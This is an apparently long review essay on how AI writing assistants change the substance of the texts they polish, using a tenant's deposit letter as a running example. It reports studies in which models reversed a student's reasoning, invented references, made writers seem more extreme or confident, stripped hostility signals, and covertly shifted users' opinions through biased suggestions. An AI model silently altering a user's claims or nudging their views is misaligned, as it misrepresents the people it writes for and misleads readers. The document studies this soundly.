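In one example, a student had concluded that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to edit for grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This made the sentence illogical, because the new reason supports the opposite conclusion. Claude Haiku also made the conclusion more certain by deleting "perhaps", and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

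Abdulhai and colleagues judge from such examples that the models moved the essays towards support for self-driving cars. They didn't score the stance of all 86 essays, so the examples are weaker evidence of directional bias than the audit by Tsirtsis and colleagues. Essays can also move in the same direction without favoring a side, for instance if they all become more formal.

The grammar results are less alarming given that the models also received the expert's comments, which dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A model that changed the argument may have been following those comments. On one of the embedding measures, grammar edits moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 without the comments and about three times as much with them (0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini). The "minimal" instruction was also loose, since it told the model to rewrite the essay at a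 similar length. Asking only for grammar edits seems to do little damage on average, though one swapped pair of words can still ruin a letter.

Embeddings are poor at detecting such a swap. Van Nuenen (2026) used a closely related embedding model in *Voice Under Revision* and reached almost the opposite conclusion about meaning. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 personal stories, and the rewrites had an average similarity to the originals of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Van Nuenen concludes that the models mainly changed style. But similarity scores like these depend heavily on topic and vocabulary. "The landlord had a right to the deposit" and "The landlord had no right to the deposit" would probably score as very similar, although they take opposite sides of the dispute.

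### What happens to the reasons

Van Nuenen also counted particular kinds of words. Words that link a reason to a conclusion, such as "because" and "therefore", became rarer in the rewrites, while abstract nouns such as "situation" became more common. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the stylistic changes overall by about a third, but the linking words still declined. Losing them would matter in an argument. If a tenant writes that the deposit is due *because* the inventory lists no damage, and the rewording only mentions the deposit and the inventory, the landlord has to work out the connection and has no incentive to do so.

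An older study initially seems to suggest that models remove many of the reasons in a text. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked several open models to improve argumentative texts, including three successive drafts of the same student essays on self-driving cars. The average number of premises, meaning sentences that support a claim, fell by 4.9 for the first draft, 6.6 for the second and 8.9 for the third, while the number of claims hardly changed.

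However, Huber and Niklaus counted premises by the sentence. The model they studied most closely, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, merged sentences five to eight times per essay and deleted fewer than one sentence on average. Most of the missing premises are therefore probably still there, inside longer sentences, as Huber and Niklaus suspect. But they also found that Llama invented extra references when the original cited sources, and a tenant's letter that cites a made-up clause of the lease is worse than one that cites nothing. Their conclusion that the meaning of the texts does not change is therefore too generous.

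Average sentiment moved slightly towards neutral, from 0.13 in the human texts to 0.11 in Llama's rewrites, on a scale from −1 to +1. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the models they tested used more emotional words on the same student essays. Both findings can hold, because positive and negative words both increased, and those increases can cancel out in an average. Neither result is strong evidence about stance, since a letter can be neutral in sentiment and still make a firm demand, as Longmont's form letter does.

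### Essays that take no side

A text can also lose its position without adopting the opposite one. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. About half of the group with access used it only for advice or information, or not at all. The rest had it write much of the essay. The researchers then used GPT-4o to classify each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, arguing that it doesn't, or staying neutral.

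The share of neutral essays was 69% higher, in relative terms, among heavy AI users than among people who didn't use AI. Heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote without AI.

Abdulhai and colleagues write that heavy use "led to" the neutral essays, but their design can't establish this. They assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more likely to let the model write the essay, and they might have written something neutral anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, though it would dilute any effect of heavy use. The study also concerns people who let a model write for them, which is very different from having it fix the tone of a finished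 letter. It is most relevant to a tenant who types "write to my landlord about the deposit" without saying what the landlord did wrong.

### Random loss and directional bias

When an assistant weakens a tenant's letter, it makes little difference to that tenant whether it also weakens other people's, but the overall pattern matters a great deal to tenants as a group. Suppose an assistant weakens one letter in five. If it weakens tenants' and landlords' letters equally often, neither group gains an overall advantage, though some individuals lose out. If nearly all the weakened letters come from tenants, the assistant is helping landlords.

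The two problems also differ in who can detect them. A careful tenant can notice that a rewording has dropped the accusation, but detecting that the assistant drops accusations more often for tenants than for landlords requires many letters from both sides. In simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues, directional biases also grew as they spread through a social network.

An assistant whose average bias is close to zero can still do harm by misrepresenting both parties. Suppose 1 means that the tenant is entirely right and 0 means that the landlord is. If an assistant moves the tenant's letter from 0.9 to 0.7 and the landlord's reply from 0.1 to 0.3, the average bias is zero, but both parties now sound less sure of their case than they are. A tester therefore needs to measure how far each message moves as well as which way the messages move on average.

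### Requests for civility

The studies so far tested general polishing. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked for posts that were improved, engaging or polished, Huber and Niklaus asked for better arguments, and van Nuenen asked for improved or rewritten stories. Abdulhai and colleagues used instructions ranging from grammar correction to expansion. None of them asked a model to make an angry message civil, which is the main job of a dispute assistant.

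Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, come closer. They had models edit 225 arguments from online discussions to make them more "appropriate", which meant fixing excessive emotion and unwillingness to engage, but also unclear reasoning and spelling mistakes. They checked whether each edited sentence stayed close enough in meaning to the original, using a threshold based on how much human editors change. 80% of Gemini 2.5's edits passed, and 94% of GPT-5's did. Even GPT-5 therefore changed the sentence too much in 6% of its edits, and a letter may need several edits.

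Repeated editing moved arguments further from their original content. Ziegenbein and colleagues ran their own system, which they had trained to edit more like a human, on its own output for 11 rounds. Each edited sentence stayed fairly close to its previous version, but the whole argument's similarity to the original fell from 0.74 after the first round to about 0.50 after the last. Human judges who compared the versions for overall quality still ranked the eleventh-round version first 82% of the time. A tenant who keeps pressing "make it more polite" could end up with a letter that reads better but has less to do with the deposit.

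Research on removing toxic language has run into the same difficulty. *Text Detoxification* (2025) reports that rewrites in the public datasets for this task often deviate from the original stance. Developers use such datasets to train new systems, which can perpetuate the problem. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase toxic texts, acknowledges that some have no non-toxic version with the same meaning. An assistant can delete a message that consists only of an insult, or leave it alone, but can't reword it faithfully.

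Ziegenbein and colleagues measured how much meaning changes, but not whether one side's arguments change more than the other's. Even an unbiased model may well affect the two sides unequally, because an angry message gives it more to change than a calm one. The angrier side will therefore tend to lose more of its argument. In a deposit dispute that is probably the tenant, who is missing the money and may have waited weeks for an answer. Testing the model on equally angry letters from both sides would show whether it favors landlords, but real letters are needed to see which side loses more in practice.

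## Do authors correct the changes, and do readers' opinions follow them?

A developer can reply that the assistant only suggests a rewording and the author decides whether to send it. A tenant who sees "I'm a little confused about my deposit" can put the accusation back. This defense works only if authors notice a change of substance, object to it and fix it. If they don't, the harm depends on how readers respond to the altered text.

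### What writers let through

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested the defense on political opinions. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each responded to three propositions from a pool of 100. For each, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) then produced its own version from the rating, the reasons or the whole paragraph. The writers had to edit this version until they felt it reflected their opinion.

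Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of those edits were minor. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI paragraph to their own, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. Saving effort can't explain the preference, because they had already written their own paragraphs.

Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. The table compares their impressions of the same writers, with and without AI help, on scales from 0 to 100. The AI paragraphs include the writers' edits, and the comparison leaves out the 16% of cases in which writers clearly preferred their own text.

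| Readers' impression | Change with AI help |
|---|---|
| Political opinion is extreme | +4.5 |
| Writer is confident | +7.8 |
| Writer is open to changing their views | −0.8 |
| Writer is friendly | +4.5 |
| Writer is angry | −3.7 |
| Paragraph is clear | +9.5 |
| Paragraph is informative | +23.4 |

Readers saw the writers as friendlier and less angry, which is the effect a tone assistant is meant to have, but also as more extreme, more certain, better educated and richer.

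Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers' opinions with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that the AI paragraphs made those impressions less accurate. This suggests that the models weren't simply expressing the writers' opinions better than the writers could. Many writers who felt that the model had captured their view were probably mistaken about how they would come across.

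The distortion was smaller when the model was given more text. Averaged over 20 scales, it was 10.5 points when the model was given only a rating, 6.0 when it was asked to "improve" a full paragraph, and 4.8 when it was asked to "rewrite" one. The distortion from an assistant that adjusts the tone of a finished letter should be nearer the lower end of this range.

The writers had nothing at stake in these paragraphs, and a tenant who is owed $1,500 would probably read more carefully. But the writers had two advantages that a tenant usually lacks: they had just set out their own view in full and could compare the AI version with it, and they had explicit instructions to correct that version.

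### More extreme, yet sometimes more neutral

These results seem to conflict with Abdulhai and colleagues' study of essays on money and happiness, in which heavy AI users more often took no side. The tasks differed, though, in what the models were given. In the British study, the model always received a position. A model told only that someone's agreement is 70 out of 100, and asked for 100 to 150 words, can easily produce arguments in favor and leave out whatever doubts kept the rating from being higher. The essay writers could ask for text without stating a view, and a model given only a question may well discuss both sides. The essay writers also chose how much to use the model, which may explain part of the difference.

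The measures differed too. Sorting essays into "for", "against" and "neutral" can't show whether a supporter has become a stronger supporter, which is what the British readers' ratings could pick up. Directional bias is different again. Suppose one author's stance is 20 on a scale from 0 to 100 and another's is 80:

| Effect of the assistant | First author | Second author | Average stance | Average distance from 50 |
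|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| More extreme | 15 | 85 | 50 | 35 |
| More neutral | 40 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Directional bias | 30 | 90 | 60 | 30 |

An assistant that exaggerates both sides may leave the average stance unchanged, and the average distance from the middle doesn't show whether the assistant favors one side. The same assistant could also affect users differently. It could harden the letter of a tenant who types out a complaint, but write something noncommittal for a tenant who types only "deposit".

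In a private dispute, the false confidence may do more damage than the extremity. Röttger and colleagues found that writers whose own paragraphs seemed unsure (10th percentile for confidence) gained 18.3 points, while those who seemed sure (90th percentile) gained only 2.6. Readers therefore became less able to tell unsure writers from sure ones. A landlord who can see that a tenant doubts their position on the cleaning charge but not on the broken window knows where a compromise is possible. If the tenant sounds certain about both, the landlord may not suggest one.

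### Warnings

Writers didn't want all of these changes. Röttger and colleagues asked them to rate how acceptable various effects of AI would be. Making their writing clearer got an average rating of 81 out of 100, but making their political stance seem more extreme got 35. Perhaps the writers accepted the AI paragraphs because they didn't know about the side effects.

A second study, with 669 new writers, tested this. Some had to click through a warning before editing the AI paragraph, and again before choosing between the two versions. One warning mentioned unwelcome effects, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Another mentioned welcome effects, such as greater clarity, and a third mentioned both. Writers without a warning edited 23.1% of the paragraphs, and none of the warnings reliably changed how often people edited or which version they preferred.

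Each warning went to only 154 to 185 writers, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The warnings were also general, and a writer who learns that AI "tends to" exaggerate still has to find the exaggeration in the paragraph on the screen. A label listing what a particular rewording had dropped would spare the tenant that search, but the study didn't test anything that specific. Its result is stronger evidence against the standard disclaimer at the bottom of a chat window than against labels in general.

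Some writers may also have understood the warning and accepted seeming more extreme in return for sounding clear and confident. They liked sounding that way, and readers tended to see clear, confident writers as more extreme. When the researchers later reduced the extremity by selecting among a model's outputs, writers liked the paragraphs less. A tenant might similarly accept a weaker claim in return for a letter that sounds professional.

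### Authors who come to agree with the assistant

An author who has adopted the assistant's view will see nothing to correct. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 for how to continue whenever they paused, and hidden instructions made the suggestions favor either the view that social media is good or the view that it is bad. The slant of the suggestions influenced both what participants wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

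AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that people who wrote with a biased AI assistant were about twice as likely to write in agreement with it as people who wrote without one, and most didn't notice the bias.

Newer experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, extended this to more contentious questions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons among them. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The suggestions moved people more than a plain list of the same arguments did, so encountering the arguments while writing seems to add to their effect.

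Opinions also shifted among participants who accepted none of the suggested text. This weakens the defense that authors approve every message, because an author who keeps a suggestion out of the letter has still read it. Warnings failed here too. The researchers told people before or after the task that the AI was biased, but co-author Mor Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens while people write. They interviewed 19 people who had just used an opinionated assistant to write a post about social media, playing back each person's session and asking what they had been thinking at each point. They also analyzed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

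Bhat and colleagues describe a three-step process they call "reactive writing". First, a suggestion appears during a pause and captures the writer's attention, so the writer reads an idea instead of searching for one. Next, the writer decides whether to include it, usually by asking whether they agree with it. This is a much easier test to pass than whether they would have said it themselves. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Finally, the writer personalizes the idea by changing some words or adding an example from their own life, and by then it feels like their own.

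Participants said they felt in control because they could reject or change anything. But they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant suggested. Some who disagreed with a suggestion wrote a rebuttal to it, so the suggestion still determined what they wrote about.

The session records fit these accounts. Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had roughly four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in words they had typed themselves. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever the writer had begun, so someone already writing about addiction would have seen more suggestions about it. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, while those with the favorable one wrote more about connecting with people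 around the world.

These experiments are good evidence that a writing assistant can change its user's mind, but they don't measure how much an ordinary one does, because the researchers made their assistants one-sided on purpose. Jakesch and colleagues had to add a second hidden instruction in the middle of the participant's text, because GPT-3 otherwise tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side. An assistant without such instructions would presumably adapt to its user more and push them less.

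Autocomplete also acts earlier, suggesting words before people have finished thinking, whereas a tenant who drafts a complaint and then asks for a calmer version has already decided what to say. The experiments are closer to a tenant opening a blank message and accepting "I understand these things can take time" as the first sentence. The tenant then has to make the rest of the message fit that sentence, and may start to think of reasons why the landlord needs more time.

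### Hostility that readers can't recover

A reader who knows that people use AI assistants might suspect that a polite letter began as a furious one, and try to correct for the change. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, tested whether such a correction is possible. They had four open-weight models polish online messages, with the request "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." Then they had other AI models act as readers and estimate qualities such as the sender's hostility, politeness and distress.

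To measure how much of a signal survived polishing, the researchers compared readers' estimates with human ratings of the original messages. For toxicity, the correlation was 0.83 when readers saw the originals and 0.345, or 42% as high, when they saw versions polished by Llama 3.1 8B. Politeness kept 67% of its signal, and irony, topic and overall sentiment kept almost all of theirs.

Some of this loss would be harmless if readers could learn to reinterpret the new style. To test this, Chen and Chen trained new readers on polished messages. The correlation for toxicity rose from 0.345 to 0.533, 39% of the way back to 0.83. For politeness, the new readers recovered 54% of the loss. Telling a general-purpose language model that an AI had polished the message, and asking it to judge what the original writer felt, recovered only 6% of the loss for toxicity. The rest seems to be gone because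 polishing turns mildly irritated and openly hostile messages into nearly the same text. The landlord can't tell which kind the tenant wrote just from knowing that an assistant polished the letter.

People want a dispute assistant to remove hostility, but doing so can hide how close the writer is to taking the matter further. In a simulation, Chen and Chen had half of the senders use an assistant to polish their messages, then ranked all senders by apparent toxicity. The ranking identified 73% of the most hostile senders who hadn't used the assistant, but 6% of those who had. If a housing office dealt with the angriest complaints first, tenants who asked for help with their tone could end up lower in the queue.

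Polishing can preserve social signals better than this. Given the same request, Qwen3 14B changed 10% of the text, compared with Llama's 36%, and kept at least 94% of every signal. Across models and requests, the toxicity signal fell by nearly 10 percentage points for each additional tenth of the text that changed. Translating the messages into German and back changed 21% of the text but kept 92% of the toxicity signal, so the loss comes mainly from what the models remove, not from rewording. Llama, for example, deleted profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it.

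The readers in these tests were models, and people may do better, especially if they know the sender. For example, a landlord who has ignored three phone calls from a tenant has other reasons to think the tenant is angry. The human readers in the British study saw only a small drop in anger, but the opinion paragraphs they rated probably contained little anger to begin with.

A rewrite can also lose claims while keeping the topic and sentiment. In one example, Llama turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". The topic is the same and the outlook is still gloomy, but the claim about who will be to blame is gone.

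### Do readers believe what they read?

Two further studies by Röttger and colleagues tested whether readers act on these impressions. In the first, 802 people played a trust game in which they received 20 pence for each paragraph they read and could pass any part of it to the author. They were told that the author would receive triple the amount and could send some back, so passing on more showed more trust. They passed on 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted.

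In the second, 7,996 people rated their agreement with political propositions before and after reading a paragraph on each. AI-assisted paragraphs moved their ratings 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position, on a 100-point scale, than paragraphs written without AI. An edit that the author doesn't correct can therefore influence readers' opinions, though a single paragraph has little effect.

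Both effects depended on how differently readers had seen the writer's two versions:

| Advantage of AI-assisted text | Little distortion | High distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 20 pence) | +0.58 | +2.49 |
| Persuasion (out of 100 points) | None detected | +2.87 |

Röttger and colleagues conclude that the effects come from distortion specifically, not from AI assistance in general, but that may be too strong. They picked the 200 pairs of paragraphs with the most distortion and the 200 with the least, rather than assigning distortion at random. In their main study, AI changed readers' impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak. The high-distortion pairs therefore probably include many of the least convincing human paragraphs, which almost any competent rewrite would have improved. The distortion score also counted gains in clarity and information, so a pair would score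 highly if the writer had a good case but explained it badly.

In a dispute, an assistant that supplies a better argument has still changed the substance. But these paragraphs provide little evidence about help with tone, because the models wrote all of them from the writers' lists of reasons and had to build the arguments themselves. An assistant that only softened a finished letter would have fewer opportunities to strengthen the letter's argument, and might well weaken it.

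### How a small bias could grow

A shift of one or two points in one conversation hardly matters, but an assistant that edits everyone's posts can repeat it many times. Tsirtsis and colleagues modeled this mathematically, using a standard account of how opinions spread that sociologist Noah Friedkin and mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990.

Each person has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favor). In every round, people form a new opinion from two ingredients: the opinion they started with, and the opinions they read in other people's posts. For person *i*, the rule is

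xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(0) is person *i*'s initial opinion, and λᵢ is the weight they keep on it, which measures how stubborn they are. Wᵢⱼ is the share of attention that person *i* gives to person *j*, and these shares add up to 1. The function f represents the assistant, and converts the opinion that *j* holds into the opinion that *j*'s edited post expresses. Without an assistant, f(x) = x.

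If the assistant turns every opinion x into 0.9x + 0.07, someone at 0.5 comes across as 0.52, and someone at 0.9 as 0.88. An opinion of 0.7 stays the same, so 0.7 is the assistant's neutral point. The assistant moves every other opinion a tenth of the way toward it.

Now suppose that everyone puts a weight of 0.2 on their initial opinion, and that the average opinion is 0.5. Editing everyone's posts once moves the average expressed opinion by 0.02. After reading these posts, people hold an average opinion of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516. They then write new posts from their new opinions, and the assistant pushes those towards 0.7 as well. The average reaches 0.528 in the second round and 0.536 in the third. It stops moving at the value A for which

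A = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9A + 0.07)

This gives 0.28A = 0.156, so A is about 0.557. The final shift of 0.057 is almost three times the effect of a single edit.

More generally, if everyone has the same stubbornness λ and the assistant's slope is m (0.9 here), the final shift equals the effect of one edit multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

In this case the multiplier is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.86. The bias grows only when the multiplier is above 1, which requires m(1 − λ) to be greater than λ. For this assistant, λ must be below about 0.47. If people put a weight of 0.6 on their initial opinions, the final shift is only 0.0125, less than the effect of one edit.

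The result also assumes that everyone uses the assistant for every post, that it always edits in the same way, and that people keep reading and posting for many rounds. It assumes that nobody's posts have more influence overall than anyone else's, that authors never undo the edits, and that readers take the edited posts at face value. The average opinion must also start away from the assistant's neutral point of 0.7, because otherwise it would stay there.

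The British experiments give some support to the assumption about authors, because they left 77% of the AI paragraphs untouched. The experiments fit less well with a weight of 0.8 on other people's posts. Reading one paragraph changed opinions only slightly, so a "round" in the model would have to stand for a long period of reading. The assistant in the example also pulls everyone towards the same point, whereas the British readers thought AI made writers sound more extreme. An assistant that exaggerated both sides equally would leave the average at 0.5, but everyone would be reading opponents who seemed angrier or more stubborn.

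Tsirtsis and colleagues ran simulations that relaxed some of these assumptions. They used a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, let stubbornness vary, and estimated f from edits that Gemma 3 12B had made to real posts. With 60% of users relying on the assistant, the average opinion on abortion always moved in the direction of Gemma's bias, by up to 8.9 times the effect of a single edit, the largest ratio in any setting they tried. The users' opinions and the way they updated them were simulated, so the results show how a bias could spread but don't measure how far one has spread.

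The members of a tenants' forum might form a network like this, though two people arguing over a deposit don't. If one assistant edited all the members' posts and made each landlord sound slightly more reasonable, other tenants' complaints would seem milder than they really were. Each member might then conclude that their own complaint was excessive.

The function f can also describe an AI system that explains posts to readers without changing them. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited one such feature, "Explain this post" on X, by asking the platform's model, Grok, to explain 39 posts in favor of abortion rights and 39 against. For posts in favor, 35% of Grok's statements supported the author's position and 10% opposed it. For posts against, most of the statements supported the author's position and 4% opposed it. The difference depended largely on one line in X's instructions, which asked for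 insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". When the researchers removed that line, they no longer found a statistically significant bias.

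## Can tone alone change what people conclude?

Suppose an assistant avoids every kind of leakage and changes only the tone of the tenant's letter, keeping the accusation, the reasons and the sum demanded. The landlord could still react differently, for instance because a polite writer seems more reasonable. "I think" and "perhaps" also suggest doubt, even if the assistant added them only as a courtesy. The landlord may read "I understand why the carpet worried you" as an admission that the tenant damaged the carpet, though it only acknowledges the landlord's feelings. And a calm letter conveys less grievance, so the landlord may guess that the tenant won't go to court.

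Seeming reasonable should help the tenant's case, while seeming unsure, conciliatory or untroubled should hurt it. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to change a message's tone without changing its claims, and few experiments fully achieve this.

### What makes wording receptive

The most relevant research concerns conversational receptiveness, which Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational receptiveness*, turned into something measurable. They developed an algorithm that identifies the words and phrases that make a message receptive. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, a follow-up with a combined sample of 17,184, gives the weights in an updated version:

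| Feature | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and acknowledgment | "you are right", "I understand" | About +0.26 each |
| Hedging and subjectivity | "maybe", "I think" | About +0.04 each |
| Positive emotion | "great" | +0.029 |
| Reasoning | "because", "therefore" | −0.004 |
| Negative emotion | "terrible" | −0.006 |
| Explicit disagreement | "I don't agree" | −0.023 |
| Limiting adverbs | "just", "only" | −0.053 |
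| Negation | "did not", "never" | −0.071 |

Some of these features affect substance as well as tone. The algorithm scores "I understand that you found a stain" about as highly as "you are right about the stain," although only the second gives up part of the case. It also penalizes negation, which a tenant may need often, to say that the carpet was *not* new or that the landlord did *not* return the money. An assistant that maximized this score would damage the substance of many letters. A more careful one could sound receptive and keep the claim by writing, "I understand that you see the stain differently. The move-in inventory lists it, so the full deposit is due."

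Receptiveness also differs from politeness. According to Harvard Kennedy School slides on this research, people asked to sound more receptive use politeness and formality instead of engagement. A tenant who asks an assistant for something "more polite" may therefore be asking for the wrong thing.

Yeomans and colleagues studied the consequences of receptiveness in several settings. When government executives discussed contentious policies, those who scored as more receptive struck others as better teammates and advisers. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness didn't predict this. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. When writers followed a "receptiveness recipe" based on the algorithm, readers found them more desirable as future partners and their messages more persuasive.

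The Wikipedia result is only a correlation, and editors who write receptively may also make less provocative edits. The recipe experiment comes closer to showing that tone persuades, but readers who call a message persuasive haven't necessarily changed their minds. The writers also composed their own messages, so the recipe may have changed their arguments as well as their tone.

Minson, Hagmann and Luo (2023) compared receptiveness with deliberate persuasion in *Beyond persuasion*, using preregistered experiments about Covid vaccines. Supporters of vaccination wrote to, or talked live with, people who were hesitant. The researchers told some supporters to be as persuasive as possible and trained others in receptiveness. The trained supporters seemed more reasonable and trustworthy than people writing in their natural tone, and were as persuasive as those trying to persuade.

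That could mean receptive wording persuades people as well as determined argument does, or that neither changed many minds about vaccines. But the extra trust could matter in a dispute even if receptive wording is no more persuasive. A landlord who trusts the tenant may take their word that they paid for cleaning instead of asking for a receipt.

A tenant might still fear that a courteous letter invites the landlord to push harder. The follow-up took this possibility seriously, because hedging can look like uncertainty and one person's deference can encourage the other to dominate. Instead, when one person was trained in receptiveness, that person's political opponent became more receptive too. But these people were exchanging written opinions about politics and had no money to gain by refusing to compromise. A landlord does, and can reply "I completely understand your frustration" while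 still keeping the deposit.

### Insults under a balanced article

If civil wording can change a reader's conclusions, rude wording should too. In *The "Nasty Effect"*, Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014) had Americans read a newspaper blog post about nanotechnology, followed by either civil or uncivil comments. UW-Madison (2013) puts the sample at 2,338. The balanced post covered both the antibacterial benefits of tiny silver particles and the risk that they contaminate water. According to Scientific American's *Academic tone-trolling*, the two sets of comments differed only in tone. One rude comment, quoted in St. Louis Public Radio's *The Nasty Effect* (2013), told readers who didn't see the technology's benefits "you're an idiot".

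The rude comments polarized readers' perceptions of risk. Among people who saw them, strong supporters of nanotechnology perceived less risk and weak supporters perceived more. Highly religious readers also perceived more risk, while less religious readers perceived less. *On Online Trolls and Blogs* (2013) notes that Anderson and colleagues had also expected familiarity with nanotechnology to matter, but it made no significant difference.

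If the effect is real, an assistant that removes insults from a comment section changes what readers conclude, even if it leaves every commenter's position intact. Many people would welcome the change, since insults provide no information about silver particles. But the assistant would still be influencing readers' views as well as the process of the discussion.

The effect may not be robust, however. *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* (2020), a replication at the University of Zurich, found no such effect for nanotechnology, and found one for nuclear power that depended on people's prior attitudes. But the replication divided only 162 participants between the two technologies, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as the original.

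Rudeness doesn't necessarily make a message less convincing, either. *Uncivil yet persuasive* (2024) describes experiments with 1,340 people in Switzerland and 1,820 in the United States. Participants gave their opinion on a controversial issue before and after reading persuasive information in a civil or an uncivil version. The researchers had expected incivility to weaken the message, but it didn't necessarily. Uncivil messages appealed more to people with darker personality traits in both countries, and to people with more populist attitudes in the American study. A civil letter may therefore be less effective with some landlords, though a tenant rarely knows which ones.

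The evidence that tone affects trust is stronger than the evidence that it affects opinions about issues. Van't Riet and Van Stekelenburg (2022), in *The Effects of Political Incivility on Political Trust and Political Participation*, combined 35 experimental studies and found that political incivility lowers political trust by about 0.19 standard deviations, a small effect. The findings on participation were less consistent.

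### The same disagreement from a blunt and a receptive chatbot

Hruschka and Appel report one of the closest tests of tone alone in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*. They ran two preregistered experiments in early 2025, with 1,035 Americans in total. They identified which of four issues each person held the most extreme view on: the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation or energy policy. The person then sent at least six messages to a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, that argued against that view.

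Hruschka and Appel changed only the instructions about the chatbot's manner. One version was blunt. Another was receptive and ended its messages with signs of active listening, mainly questions. The first experiment also included a receptive version without those signs. A control group had a pleasant chat about firefighters.

Compared with the control group, people moved towards the middle by 0.28 standard deviations after talking to the blunt chatbot and by 0.27 after talking to the receptive, listening one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Tone did affect how participants felt about people who disagreed with them. Those who had talked to the receptive, listening chatbot were warmer towards opponents than those who had talked to the blunt one, by 0.31 standard deviations on one measure and 0.55 on another. They were also more willing to talk to opponents in future. The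 version without active listening didn't reliably make people warmer than the firefighter chat did, so polite phrases may not be enough.

These results fit the gun-law chats, in which rewording increased goodwill without detectably moving opinions on guns. They suggest that tone affects people's feelings but that arguments are what change their positions. They can't rule out an effect of tone on positions, though, because the confidence interval for the difference between the chatbots extends to 0.20 standard deviations, or about 70% of the effect of arguing at all. The chatbots also wrote their own counterarguments. If the receptive one conceded points that the blunt one contested, its case may have been weaker, which could have hidden a persuasive effect of its tone.

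Tone might also change a settlement without changing anyone's position. In these experiments, the chatbot that listened receptively made people more willing to admit the limits of what they knew about the issue. A tenant who still believes the landlord owes the whole deposit may accept half after becoming less sure of proving it.

### Equal help, unequal effects

Tone creates a further problem when the parties get different amounts of help, or start from different levels of anger. Suppose the tenant has written a furious letter and the landlord a calm one. A housing adviser reads both and rates each writer from 0 to 10 on how reasonable and how badly wronged they seem. The assistant preserves every claim. The numbers are invented:

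| Who uses the assistant | Seems reasonable: tenant / landlord | Seems wronged: tenant / landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 / 7 | 9 / 4 |
| Landlord only | 3 / 8 | 9 / 3 |
| Tenant only | 8 / 7 | 5 / 4 |
| Both | 8 / 8 | 5 / 3 |

The facts about the carpet are the same in every case. If only the tenant uses the assistant, the tenant goes from seeming much less reasonable than the landlord to seeming slightly more reasonable. If only the landlord uses it, the landlord's lead grows from 4 points to 5.

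One remedy is to give both parties the same assistant. This treats them equally, but it can still help or hurt the tenant, depending on the adviser. The assistant changes the tenant's ratings much more than the landlord's because the tenant's letter contains more anger. An adviser who sides with whoever seems more reasonable would have favored the landlord by 4 points but now sees a tie. An adviser who looks for the more serious grievance would have favored the tenant by 5 points but now favors the tenant by only 2.

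Help for one party can also change that party's own attitude. In the vaccine experiments, people trained in receptiveness thought better of their untrained counterparts. Similarly, a tenant who is the only one with an assistant might become more forgiving than the landlord. The comparison is loose, though, because the vaccine supporters learned a technique and applied it themselves, whereas the tenant may just click "accept". The landlord's attitude should also soften somewhat if receptive messages tend to draw receptive replies.

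Helping only one side of a dispute can be fair. If a letting agent already has polished templates, an assistant for the tenant may reduce an existing imbalance.

### Who decides what counts as civil?

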